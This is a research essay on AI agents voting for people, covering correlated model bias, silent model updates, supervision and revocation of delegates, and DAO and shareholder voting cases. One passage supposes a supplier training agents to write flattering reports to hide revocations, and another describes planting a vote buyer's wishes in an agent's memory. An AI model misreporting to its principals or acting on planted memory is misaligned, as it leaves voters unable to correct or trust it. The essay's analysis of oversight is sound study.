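These models had no voter to represent. An agent that knows a lot about its user should depend less on the model's own leanings, and its errors should be less similar to other agents' errors. But that information may not remove the lean. The models in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* had over 500 answers from each person. They still favoured government regulation of fees more than those people did, and were more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. These errors go in one direction, like the 300 votes in the example.

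*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, points to a loss of variety. It compared the votes of 180 students on how to divide 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects in Zurich with votes by GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on the same list, cast with and without a description of each student's preferences. The models' choices depended on the order of the list and varied less from voter to voter than the students' did. Describing the student helped. Making the models' answers more random made their votes more varied but less like the students'.

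An organisation would need to know how correlated errors are among agents that vote for real people, but no study here measured that. The 0.39 and 0.77 come from fact-finding tasks, so they are only a warning of what that correlation could be.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change thousands of delegates overnight. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups from three companies to score 40 actions by American presidents, twice a day for 30 days. Different set-ups disagreed about whether an action had done good or harm in only about 4% of same-day comparisons. Waiting a month usually changed a score less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

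But Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that users could easily miss. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, its scores became milder and its stated confidence dropped by about one point on a five-point scale. The main visible sign was a renamed option. On five days in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores than usual, then returned to normal on the day Anthropic released its successor. Vasilyev couldn't find a cause, and Anthropic's published instructions for the model had not changed.

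A new version of a model can also treat some users differently than the old one did. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, giving each simulated user a random political identity. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. The average position stayed flat between the two versions, so an audit that measured only the average would have missed the change.

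Updates also do not move steadily in one direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how evenly they handle politically opposed requests. GPT-5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 43% and GPT-5.5 57%. A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not, because suppliers can point the name at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test that compared ChatGPT-5 with itself two months later, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

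### Voting for people who stay away

Inaccurate AI delegates can still improve a result if many people would otherwise not vote. *Generative AI voting* tested this with a 2023 vote in Aarau on which local projects to fund. The researchers used surveys to identify voters with low political engagement, low digital skills or little trust in institutions, and treated them as likely abstainers. They removed these people's ballots, had language models fill in replacements from the survey answers, and checked whether the replacements brought the winning projects closer to those of the real vote.

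The individual ballots averaged only 5.7% similarity to the real ones, compared with 84.5% in American national elections, where the choice was much simpler. The winning projects were more similar, at about 70% under two proportional rules. One of these, the *method of equal shares*, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that the voter supported. Replacing 94 of 126 low-engagement voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost similarity than replacing randomly chosen voters.

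The voting rule explains part of this success. Under equal shares, cheap projects need few supporters, so many of them win regardless of who votes. When 80% of voters were missing and no AI was used, 84% of the winners stayed the same. A yes-or-no measure doesn't have many cheap projects to limit the effect of errors.

The simulated abstainers had also voted and filled in detailed surveys, which real abstainers may not do. Omitting their project preferences reduced the similarity more than omitting anything else. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) reports similar benefits over repeated votes when absent people have cast enough past votes for the delegates to learn their preferences.

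A variation on the earlier example shows when AI delegates help. Suppose the 6,000 agent users would not vote without their agents, and they oppose the measure by 3,300 to 2,700. The other 4,000 people support it by 2,100 to 1,900. Without the agents, the measure passes even though most people oppose it. If the model wrongly changes 2% of its users' votes from no to yes, the measure fails by 5,080 to 4,920, as it should. At 5%, it passes by 5,100 to 4,900. The agents correct the result only if the model changes no more than 200 votes, about 3.3% of its users' total.

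Some people abstain on purpose. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) notes that abstention can send a powerful message, and an agent that voted for them would erase that message. *Generative AI voting* excludes these people and recommends AI delegates only until other absent voters return.

### What an organisation can do about it

The easiest remedy is to publish results by underlying model and version, because agents with different brand names may run on the same one. In the original example, the model's users would appear to support the measure by 53% to 47%, while only 48% of everyone else would. This gap alone would not prove that the model had skewed the vote, since different kinds of people may choose different models. The organisation should therefore also ask a random sample of users how they wanted to vote. In a sample of 200, it could expect to find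 about ten wrong votes, all in the same direction. It should combine the results for models with few users, or the totals may reveal how individuals voted.

An organisation can also check before the vote whether a model favours one side, by recording the model's default position as Fulay and colleagues did. If the model strongly favours one side, the organisation should check the agents that run on it more closely on that question.

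Suppliers could also agree to freeze a model while voting is open and announce changes between votes, which would give Ana time to repeat her check with held-back answers. But freezing a model preserves its existing errors and delays urgent repairs. Announcements cover only the changes that a supplier knows about and chooses to disclose. An organisation that asked the model the same test questions every day could have noticed Opus 5's neutral spell without an announcement.

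Being free to choose a supplier helps a person whose current model misreads her in a way that others don't. It helps the group much less if the models are similar. Suppose the errors of agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.5. However many of these agents vote, they are equivalent to at most two independent voters. If people spread evenly over five models and the error correlation between models is 0.05, the limit rises to about seven. If the correlation between models is 0.4, it rises only to 2.4.

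Kohli's results are closer to the less hopeful case. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, and keeping just the best model from each company reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. A citizen with unusual views could likewise try several suppliers and find that all their delegates get her views wrong.

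Agents that abstain when they lack evidence address the cause more directly, because they don't fill gaps in their knowledge of a user with the model's own leanings. If agents had abstained for the 300 misread users, the measure would have failed 4,900 to 4,800. But abstentions can also favor one side. If agents had instead abstained for 500 opponents and no supporters, it would have passed 4,800 to 4,700.

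Whether a model abstains can depend on the user's politics and on the text it is given. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. In Barmettler's test, Gemini refused to vote on 98% of the referenda when it got a short German summary, but on only 13% when it got the full text. An organisation should therefore publish each model's abstentions alongside the votes. When it asks users how they wanted to vote, it should include those whose agents abstained.

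## Keeping principals informed when most do not look

An organisation can publish voting weights, model names and abstentions, but most of its members will never look at them. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes the aim of liquid democracy as something close to direct democracy for people with limited time and attention. But a principal who saves time by not following every issue also sees less of what her delegate does.

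### Delegates who don't turn up

*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers 18 DAOs with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals between 2021 and 2023. On average, members delegated 17% of the voting tokens. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones. Delegates who voted more often attracted more tokens, so members weren't choosing delegates at random.

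The delegates took part in only 33% of votes on average, according to Hall's summary of the study, also titled *What happens when anyone can be your representative*. This average covers every account that at least one other account had chosen, including many minor delegates. More active delegates attracted more tokens, so delegates probably cast more than a third of the votes entrusted to them.

Delegation also did little to bring in people who had not been voting. Accounts that already voted often were more likely to delegate, and Hall concludes that delegation mostly gave active voters another option.

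Some DAOs opened websites where members could compare delegates. Hall and Miyazaki compared the change in participation after a website opened with the change over the same period in DAOs without one, and found that websites significantly increased both delegation and voting. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, puts the increase in delegation at roughly 25%. If he means a relative increase, a rate of 17% would rise to about 21%. The comparison allows for trends that affected every DAO, but members who were already becoming more interested may have been the ones who got a website built. Money helps too, at least for a while. Hall, in *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, reports that people rewarded for past participation went on to delegate more. (Hall advises the crypto research team of Andreessen Horowitz, the investor in Uniswap.)

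People who delegate more don't necessarily check more. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points out that published reasons and easy switching make delegates easier to challenge, but someone still has to read the reasons and switch.

AI largely solves the problem of absent delegates, because software can vote on every proposal, but it may make the problem of inattentive principals worse. Suppose a delegate misrepresents its principal in a tenth of the votes it casts. Over 100 proposals, a human delegate who votes on 33 casts about 30 votes that the principal would accept and three that she would reject. An AI delegate that votes on all 100 casts 90 she would accept and ten she would reject. The AI probably represents her better overall, but she has about three times as many mistakes to find.

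### Shareholders who don't vote

Small shareholders have had votes for much longer than members of DAOs, and most don't use them. Individual investors hold roughly 40% of ExxonMobil's shares, and 75% of them have historically not voted, according to company figures in Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*. Someone with fifty shares has almost no chance of changing a result, and so has little reason to spend an evening reading proposals.

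People who invest through a fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street now let some of these investors choose a voting policy from a short list, which might include an environmental policy and a faith-based one. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2% of eligible investors chose one, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. Choosing a policy takes far less time than voting on every proposal, but an investor still has to notice the offer and care about it.

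Professional investors also have limited attention. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, recounts how American investment advisers came to believe that they should vote on everything and handed much of the work to a few firms that sell voting recommendations. Daly, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is openly critical of these firms, but his account suggests that people who feel obliged to cast every vote may hand AI delegates decisions that they would have done better to skip.

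### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

In 2025, ExxonMobil offered its individual shareholders the option of giving it a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends. The instruction can cover all matters, or all except contested board elections and major transactions such as mergers. Federal rules normally limit this kind of authority to one annual meeting. On 15 September 2025, SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action against the programme. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features the staff relied on, including annual reminders and the right to opt out or to override the instruction at any meeting.

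ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 shareholders had joined by March 2026. They held about 150 million shares, roughly 9% of the shares that individuals own. Owners of 119 million of these shares had chosen the instruction that covers everything.

On paper, these shareholders have a good deal of control. They still receive the usual voting papers, and any vote they cast themselves replaces the automatic one. After each meeting, the company tells them how it voted their shares. Those whose instruction covers everything also get an extra reminder before a contested election or a vote on a merger.

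The timing is less favourable. ExxonMobil cast the automatic votes for its meeting of 27 May 2026 on 8 April, the day it published the proposals. Participants then had seven weeks to replace those votes, but only by voting themselves. Opting out of the programme during that time applied only to future meetings and did not cancel the vote already cast. Other companies that copy the programme will have to send their annual reminders when they aren't seeking votes for the annual meeting, according to Computershare's *Retail voting program*. This presumably stops a company from using the reminder to campaign, but the reminder then arrives when there is nothing to vote on.

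Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* predicts that many participants will stop following the company's affairs and may not know what is on the agenda. That is plausible, but most individual shareholders weren't voting anyway. The number of participants who override an automatic vote would be a better measure of their control than the number who enrol.

The programme's critics object mainly that the instruction can only be to vote with the board. The Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund, sued on 1 December 2025. Its lawyers, BFA (2026), describe the programme as an attempt to collect a large block of perpetual votes for the board, and list the case as pending. New York City's comptroller proposed letting shareholders also choose an independent policy or a general policy of voting against management. ExxonMobil replied that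 this would be unworkable and illegal. The proposal failed with 23.5% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026).

The board had recommended a vote against the proposal, so participants' shares counted against offering them more choices unless they stepped in. Those shares were only about 4% of those represented at the meeting, too few to have decided the result. But a delegate that votes by default on the terms of its own mandate has a conflict of interest. An AI delegate should always ask its principal before voting on those terms.

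### A representative for each shareholder

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes giving each fund investor a personal AI delegate instead of a short list of policies. The delegate would learn from the investor's background, stated preferences and written reasons, and would be updated when their views change. It would estimate the probability that the investor supports each proposal. The fund would weight these probabilities by how much each person has invested, add them up, and either split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority.

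Suppose three investors own 45%, 30% and 25% of a fund, and their delegates estimate the investors' chances of supporting a proposal at 90%, 40% and 20%. The weighted support is 57.5% (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2), so a fund that votes with the majority votes yes. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, only the largest investor counts as a yes, so support drops to 45% and the fund votes no. None of the three could learn from a notice about their own delegate, however accurate, that rounding had changed the result.

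The proposal relies on such notices for oversight. Investors would learn in real time how their delegate voted and why, and could correct its reading of their views. The delegate could also point out ballot items that affect something they care about. According to the proposal, people might disengage even further, but investors who hardly vote now have little influence to lose.

That argument is reasonable for votes that nobody was using, but weaker for the proposal's more ambitious aim of a delegate that votes as the investor would after much more study. An investor can recognise a vote that contradicts her opinion, but if the delegate tells her that she would have changed her mind after reading the report, she can't easily check this without reading it. Nobody has yet tried these delegates in a real fund, and the proposal calls for pilots to measure whether explanations make investors more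 attentive or merely more trusting.

### Eight users out of 91

Habermolt, a platform where agents give opinions for their users, has tried sending notices. Each week, a language model compares an agent's recent actions with the agent's stored memory of the user and scores how likely each action is to misrepresent her. The platform emails her the highest-scoring action and a link to the page where she can edit it, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

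Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Yet 18% of opinions across the platform were revised at least once, so a few users presumably did a lot of correcting.

As with revocation, we can't tell from a low rate whether the other 83 were satisfied or unaware. But if half of the 91 had at least one opinion they would have rejected, at most about 18% of those people corrected one. Low and colleagues treat the low rate as a problem, though little depended on the opinions, and people might check more carefully if a vote could raise their rent.

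The email may also highlight the wrong actions. The scoring model can compare an opinion only with what the memory contains. If the memory contains nothing on a subject, an opinion about it contradicts nothing and may look safe, but this is when an agent is most likely to fall back on its model's usual view.

Low and colleagues suggest asking users for a review when they are already on the site, sending more frequent messages, and escalating the riskiest actions. They also suggest that users mark whether the agent misjudged them or they have changed their mind. The platform currently cannot distinguish the two, so it cannot count its agents' errors.

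When a user corrects a mistake, the correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects future opinions, but earlier opinions with the same mistake stay unchanged until she finds each one. The more the agent has done, the longer this takes. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate items, each linked to the opinions it influenced, so that one correction could be applied to all of them.

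### How programmers supervise their agents

Software developers have much more experience supervising AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for everything. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%.

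Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Another possibility is that careful supervisors are more likely to keep using the tool for 750 sessions. On difficult tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches.

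Later figures suggest that human supervision is less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a bad one. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

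The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was replacing it with an automated check when it published the result. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always fine.

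Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Plans leave more room for disagreement than routine commands, which may explain part of the difference between their rejection rates. But people do seem to push back when the agent asks rarely and about something that matters.

The evidence from coding probably overstates how well citizens would supervise their delegates. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, while a voter might give her delegate a few minutes a month. Programmers also get feedback when bad code fails, as it often does, but a voter gets no error message after a wrong vote. Like programmers, citizens would probably approve requests without reading them, but they may not get better at interrupting the way programmers do.

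The success of the automated check doesn't carry over directly either. A program needs little information about the person who gave the task to detect a command that deletes files, but to detect a wrong vote on the roof it needs information about what Ana wants, which is what her delegate may have misunderstood.

### An hour a year

Suppose Ana's agent votes on 120 matters a year, for the co-operative and in local consultations, and misrepresents her on 12 of them. She is willing to spend one hour a year checking it. She could spend half a minute on every vote and catch one in ten of the wrong ones, or spend five minutes on each of twelve votes and catch eight in ten of the wrong ones among those twelve.

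The agent can also flag the votes it is least sure about. Suppose five of the top twelve are wrong, including four of the top nine. These figures are all invented, but Anthropic's testers did about as well as Ana does in half a minute.

| How Ana spends the hour | Votes she checks | Wrong votes among them | Wrong votes she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every vote | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Studies 12 random votes | 12 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
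| Studies 12 flagged votes | 12 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Studies 9 flagged and 3 random votes | 12 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reviewing the twelve flagged votes is a much better use of her hour than approving every vote. Approving everything feels like the most control, but she catches only one mistake and the agent has to wait for her 120 times. Even if only two of the flagged votes were wrong, she would catch more mistakes by reviewing those.

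An agent should consider the stakes as well as its own uncertainty when deciding what to flag. Suppose it has a 10% chance of misreading Ana on a €600 charge and a 50% chance of misreading her on a €20 charge. The expected cost is €60 for the large charge and €10 for the small one, so she should see the large one first, even though the agent is surer about it. She should also decide which subjects are important, because an agent that has misunderstood her priorities will misjudge the stakes too. ExxonMobil similarly sends extra reminders for contested elections and mergers.

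The flags will miss any mistake that the agent makes confidently. If it is certain that Ana favours every repair, it will never flag a repair. Approving every vote would put these mistakes in front of her, but she would have only half a minute for each vote. Random checks would give her five minutes per vote, and confident mistakes would be as likely to come up as any others. Ana won't learn much from three random votes, and even with twelve she would have about a one in four chance of seeing no mistakes. But if 1,000 principals each check three, their 3,000 results are enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. The estimate would be 8% instead of 10% because the principals miss a fifth of the mistakes, but planting known errors, which a later section covers, would reveal the shortfall. Pooling the results would also show whether agents on the same model make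 the same mistakes.

A monthly summary with one line per vote would also take Ana the full hour. At half a minute per line, she would catch no more mistakes than by approving every vote, and many of the polls would already have closed. But a summary that groups votes by subject could quickly show her that the agent supported nine out of ten spending proposals. She could then correct one instruction instead of nine votes. The agent shouldn't choose the groups alone. If it infers that she cares mostly about the building, it may list an expensive roof under maintenance, where she won't see how much it cost her.

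Ana would therefore do best to spend most of her hour on a few important or doubtful votes while she can still change them, and the rest on random checks and an occasional summary by subject. When the agent asks and she doesn't reply, it should follow a rule she chose in advance rather than treat her silence as another approval.

### The record and the secret ballot

All of these checks require a record of how the agent voted. In a secret ballot, that record endangers the voter. If Ana can prove how she voted, she can sell her vote, and her landlord can demand to see the proof. A buyer has little reason to pay without proof, because Ana could take the money and vote as she likes.

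When delegates are human, a voting system can publish only the delegates' votes, so Ana can check how her delegate Clara voted while Ana's own ballot stays secret. This compromise fails with a personal AI delegate, because it votes only for Ana and publishing its votes would reveal hers.

The agent's instructions may be just as useful to a vote buyer. He could pay Ana to copy his wishes into her agent's memory, then check occasionally that they are still there. He wouldn't need to see a ballot, and software could check thousands of people's agents at once. Hall notes that people can already buy, sell or lend voting power in token-based systems.

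One way to weaken the proof is to have the agent show Ana its intended vote and reasons, then let her change the vote in private until the poll closes. The record would then show only what the agent had planned. But Ana couldn't confirm that the agent had cast the vote it showed her, so someone independent would have to test that the software casts the votes it displays. Any change she made would also have to bypass the agent, since its logs could otherwise reveal it.

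Another way is to send Ana a cryptographic proof that she could have forged herself. It convinces her because she knows she didn't forge it, but a buyer can't be sure that she didn't. This protection fails if the buyer controls her phone when the proof arrives.

How much of the record to keep should depend on whether the vote is secret. In a co-operative that votes by a show of hands, everyone knows how Ana votes, so keeping a full record takes away little of her privacy. In a public election, it would be safer to check the agent mainly on practice questions that don't count as votes. Ana can study those answers for as long as she likes, and they wouldn't prove to anyone how she voted.

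## Revoking a delegation and letting it expire

Checking a delegate is useful only if the principal acts on what she finds. She can correct the delegate, which few Habermolt users ever did, or she can end the delegation. Liquid democracy relies heavily on people's willingness to revoke, but there are few direct counts of how often they do.

### How often people take their votes back

On Cardano, a blockchain network, token holders can delegate their votes to representatives and switch representatives at any time for free. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) examined all the delegation records from September 2024 to August 2025 and found that 94% of delegators had never switched. They stayed even when their representative stopped voting or no longer shared their views, which the paper attributes to inertia.

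Some of these people had probably delegated only a few months earlier, and others may never have cared who represented them. According to DRepTalk's *What the default delegation options do*, holders have to delegate before they can withdraw the rewards earned on their tokens, and someone who picks a representative to withdraw their money has little reason to think about the choice again.

The other count comes from MakerDAO, an online lending organisation. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, recorded 666 occasions over two years on which token holders delegated tokens or added to a delegation, and 483 on which they withdrew some or all of them, or about seven withdrawals for every ten delegations or additions. Holders also had to withdraw their tokens to sell them, and MakerDAO's delegation contracts ended after a year, so people had to move their tokens even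 to stay with the same delegate. Nobody knows how many of the 483 withdrawals happened because holders were unhappy with how their delegate voted.

Publicly documented revocations tend to involve large holders or open disputes. The clearest case of a principal taking votes back from AI delegates is Arbitrum's DAO, which let its loan of seven million tokens to Event Horizon expire. Curia, one of the DAO's human delegates, objected to the project's unapproved switch to AI, a complaint about the mandate rather than any particular vote. Areta, another delegate, preferred to leave the project 100,000 tokens, because taking everything back would make it even harder to reach a *quorum*, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. A principal who depends on a delegate's turnout may hesitate to revoke the delegation even with good reason.

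### Did MakerDAO's token holders reward good votes?

Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether delegates gained votes when they voted well and lost them when they voted badly. MakerDAO's token came with a share of the profits as well as a vote, so they judged each vote by what happened to the token's price.

For each of 280 yes-or-no proposals, they looked for the day on which one side reached half of the turnout expected from the previous month's votes. That side also had to gain more than a tenth of the expected turnout that day. They then compared the token's price change that day with the change expected from movements in the wider crypto market. If the "yes" side had reached the mark, they counted the proposal as good for token holders when the price did better than expected and bad when it did worse. If the "no" side had reached it, they reversed the labels. They counted a delegate's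 vote as correct if it supported a good proposal or opposed a bad one.

In November 2021, for example, the yes side passed the mark on the third day of a vote on removing certain fees. The token rose 13.6% more than expected that day, so yes was the correct vote.

When a delegate's correctness was one standard deviation higher (about 45 percentage points), their tokens grew by 1.5 percentage points more over the next 30 days. Average growth was 2%. Fan and colleagues conclude that token holders can tell which delegates act in their interest and reward them for it.

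The measure of correctness is noisy, though, because a token's price moves for many reasons. By this measure, delegates voted correctly only 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They also voted yes 82% of the time, so a correct vote was often a yes on a day when the price happened to rise. Holders may simply delegate more after the price rises. Fan and colleagues compared their labels with the tone of forum comments on the proposals and found a correlation of 0.3, so the labels carry some information but aren't very reliable.

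The growth result is also not statistically significant when the analysis compares each delegate with their own record at other times. Two simpler results are more robust. After more correct votes, delegates were more likely to gain tokens overall, and they gained slightly more supporters, roughly one extra a month for every eleven delegates.

A few people could have produced the study's whole effect. About 38 delegates were active at any time, with an average of four supporters each, so only around 150 delegations were in force. The average supporter had delegated tokens worth about $650,000 at December 2022 prices. Suppose a delegate's four supporters hold 4,000, 300, 200 and 100 tokens. If the largest adds 80 tokens after a good month, the delegate's total grows by 1.7%, which is more than the study's effect, even if the other three haven't checked on the delegate for a year.

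So the study is some evidence that people with a great deal of money at stake pay attention. It is weak evidence about ordinary voters, and also about revocation, since a delegate's token count can grow more slowly after bad votes because fewer new people delegate to them, even if nobody revokes.

### Satisfied, or not looking?

A low revocation rate fits both satisfaction and inattention, but the two explanations make different predictions about other things:

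| Event | If principals are satisfied | If principals aren't looking |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate starts voting differently | Revocations rise | Revocations hardly change |
| The delegate stops voting | Principals leave | The delegate keeps their votes |
| Someone asks principals how the delegate voted | Most know roughly, and approve | Most don't know |
| Principals get a reminder to review their choice | Most keep it | Many change it |
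| The delegation will lapse unless they renew it | Most renew | Many let it lapse, even at a cost |

Cardano's delegators fit the right-hand column, since they stayed with representatives who had stopped voting. MakerDAO's biggest holders may fit the left-hand one. The same delegate can serve both kinds of principal, so an overall revocation rate may be an average of a few attentive people and many inattentive ones.

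Principals may also be unhappy and well informed but have no better delegate to choose. A reminder makes little difference to them unless it comes with alternatives. In 2024, Arbitrum's DAO held a *(Re)delegation Week*, in which more than fifty delegates presented themselves and members could reconsider their choice. According to *(Re)delegation Week Kick-Off and Agenda*, the delegate-listing site Tally spent a month refunding the transaction fee for choosing a delegate. An organisation could learn more from such a campaign by inviting a random half of its members first. If many more of the invited members switched than of the other half, their earlier inaction probably did not mean they were satisfied.

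### A threat that seldom has to be carried out

Revocation may also be rare because the prospect of losing votes deters delegates from misrepresenting people, so people have less reason to revoke.

Under MakerDAO's pay rules, for example, delegates who disclosed their identity, voted regularly and explained their votes earned up to $12,000 × √(tokens ÷ 10,000) a month, with a maximum of $12,000. A delegate with the average 4,598 tokens would earn about $8,100. If those tokens came equally from four supporters and one left, the delegate's pay would fall by about $1,100 a month, or $4,400 over a contract with four months left.

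Suppose somebody offers this delegate a favour in return for a bad vote, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that one supporter will notice and leave. The expected loss is $440. If she cares only about money, she should refuse a favour worth $200 but accept one worth $10,000. A small chance of being caught can prevent minor abuses, as long as she believes someone is watching. If she had 4,000 small supporters instead of four large ones, each departure would cost her almost nothing, and she would need to worry only about many people leaving together.

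On this reasoning, delegates should become less careful as their contracts near their end, because they have less to lose. Fan and colleagues raise this possibility but find no clear sign of it after controlling for the month of each vote.

An AI delegate has no salary or career to protect, so the prospect of losing Ana's vote affects its behavior only if its training or instructions make it. The company that runs the agent does have something to lose, but possibly not much, since it may lose no money if Ana stops the agent from voting and keeps using it for shopping.

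A supplier, however, can learn more from revocations than any human delegate could. If a thousand people revoke in the week after a model update, the update is a likely cause. An organisation could strengthen the threat of revocation by publishing revocation rates for each model and version, and by refusing to admit agents that run on a model many of its users have abandoned. It should count the revocations itself, because a supplier could lower the rate by hiding the revoke button or by training its agents to write more flattering reports.

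Suppliers that depend on one large principal, as Event Horizon did, have far more to lose.

### Delegates who vote on their own recall

Revocation is a much weaker threat if the delegate can help block it. In August 2024, Compound's DAO lent 300,000 tokens from its treasury to nine delegates to raise turnout. In September 2025, a member proposed taking them back. *Recall of COMP Delegated via the Delegate Race* (2025) argued that voting power should belong to people who had put their own money at risk. It also noted that the group behind the loan included two of the recipients.

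The recall failed, with almost 70% of the votes against it, according to DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* (2025). Delegates who held the lent tokens were among those voting to keep them, but they had an argument against the recall beyond self-interest. Its biggest supporter was a large holder known as Humpy, whose group had won a vote in 2024 to give itself $25 million worth of Compound's tokens, though the DAO later negotiated a reversal. One delegate told DL News that the lent tokens were a defence against this kind of takeover.

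The disputed votes from the lent tokens may have turned a near tie into a comfortable majority. *Compound Delegate Race (Cycle 2)* (2025), by the Compound Governance Working Group, which ran the programme, reports that the delegates typically used about 257,000 of the tokens, in votes with an average turnout of 668,000. If turnout on the recall was average and all of those tokens went against it, the other votes split about 211,000 to 200,000. The real figures could be quite different.

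In November 2025, the working group proposed lending another 310,000 tokens under stricter terms. It would review the delegates every six months, and any who had taken part in fewer than 80% of votes could lose their tokens. The DAO rejected this too, though voters may have objected to the loan rather than the reviews. The 80% rule would be useless for AI delegates, since software can take part in every vote and misrepresent its principal each time.

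The same report shows how much can depend on one revocation. Votes in Compound had usually exceeded the quorum by around 70%. After a major holder's delegations ended in mid-2025, the median margin fell to 22%.

When one person delegates her vote to one agent, she alone decides whether to take it back. But an organisation that lends votes to a delegate should make sure the delegate can't use those votes to block their return.

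### Delegations that run out

*Expiry* ends a delegation automatically unless the principal renews it. On MakerDAO, each delegation expired with the delegate's contract, which lasted a year. The delegate then had to open a new contract and persuade supporters to move to it, which gave delegates a good reason to remind people to renew. But supporters had anywhere from a few weeks to a full year before they had to act again, depending on when they joined, and those who joined early could forget about the delegation in that time.

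The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that hosts other people's software, times the expiry of delegations separately for each principal. Its token holders lock up tokens to vote, and can follow another voter, whose choices then count as theirs. Many followed DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, and some holders had never chosen anyone, because the system had filled in a default. In the forum thread *Increasing Decentralization & Reducing ICP Inflation with a Single Proposal*, DFINITY said it wanted to introduce expiry mainly so that everyone would have to choose whom to follow at least once and would then have a reason to reconsider regularly.

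Since early 2025, holders have had to vote directly, choose whom to follow, or confirm their existing choice every six months. If they do none of these, their voting power starts to shrink after six months and reaches its minimum after seven, when the system also deletes their choice of whom to follow. A DFINITY representative explains in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* that any of the three actions restores their voting power immediately. Holders whose choice was deleted must make it again.

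*Periodic confirmation*, the thread in which DFINITY and token holders settled the design, records several disputes:

- Some participants wanted inactive holders to keep counting towards the total from which the system calculates a majority. DFINITY replied that the network sometimes needs urgent repairs, which an absolute majority can approve at once, and that silent holders could make such a majority impossible to reach.
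- Others preferred a single reset to a recurring deadline. But people die and lose their passwords every year, so the inactive votes would build up again.
- Critics worried that a smaller total would make it cheaper to buy a majority. DFINITY answered that inactive holders' tokens stay locked, so a buyer would still need a large part of the tokens that are for sale.
- Inactive holders lose their voting rewards, and some participants wanted to share these out among active voters, so that voting would pay more when fewer people did it. DFINITY pointed out that active voters would then earn more by letting the others sleep. The final design leaves the rewards unpaid.

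By late March 2025, the rule had removed about 108 million of 497 million votes, or 22%. The figures come from Accumulating.icp, a critic of the rule who started the thread *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*. The holders of these votes were giving up money they could have kept with a click or two, and the main voting app had warned them. Satisfied people who were paying attention would surely have clicked. This is the best evidence here that much apparent loyalty is inattention, although some holders may have died, lost access or never followed anyone.

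The other 78% did not necessarily think about their choice. One direct vote on any subject counts as activity and keeps a holder's delegations in force on every other subject. People can also confirm everything with one button, and Claude Code's users showed that a routine approval may mean little.

DFINITY gained no votes, but its own share rose from 20.0% to 25.5% because the total had shrunk. Counting its followers, its share on general policy questions rose from 34% to 42%. But figures posted earlier that month in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* show that its share fell on two technical subjects, from 94.8% to 87.8% and from 86% to 81.7%, and rose on a third, from 94.5% to 97.1%.

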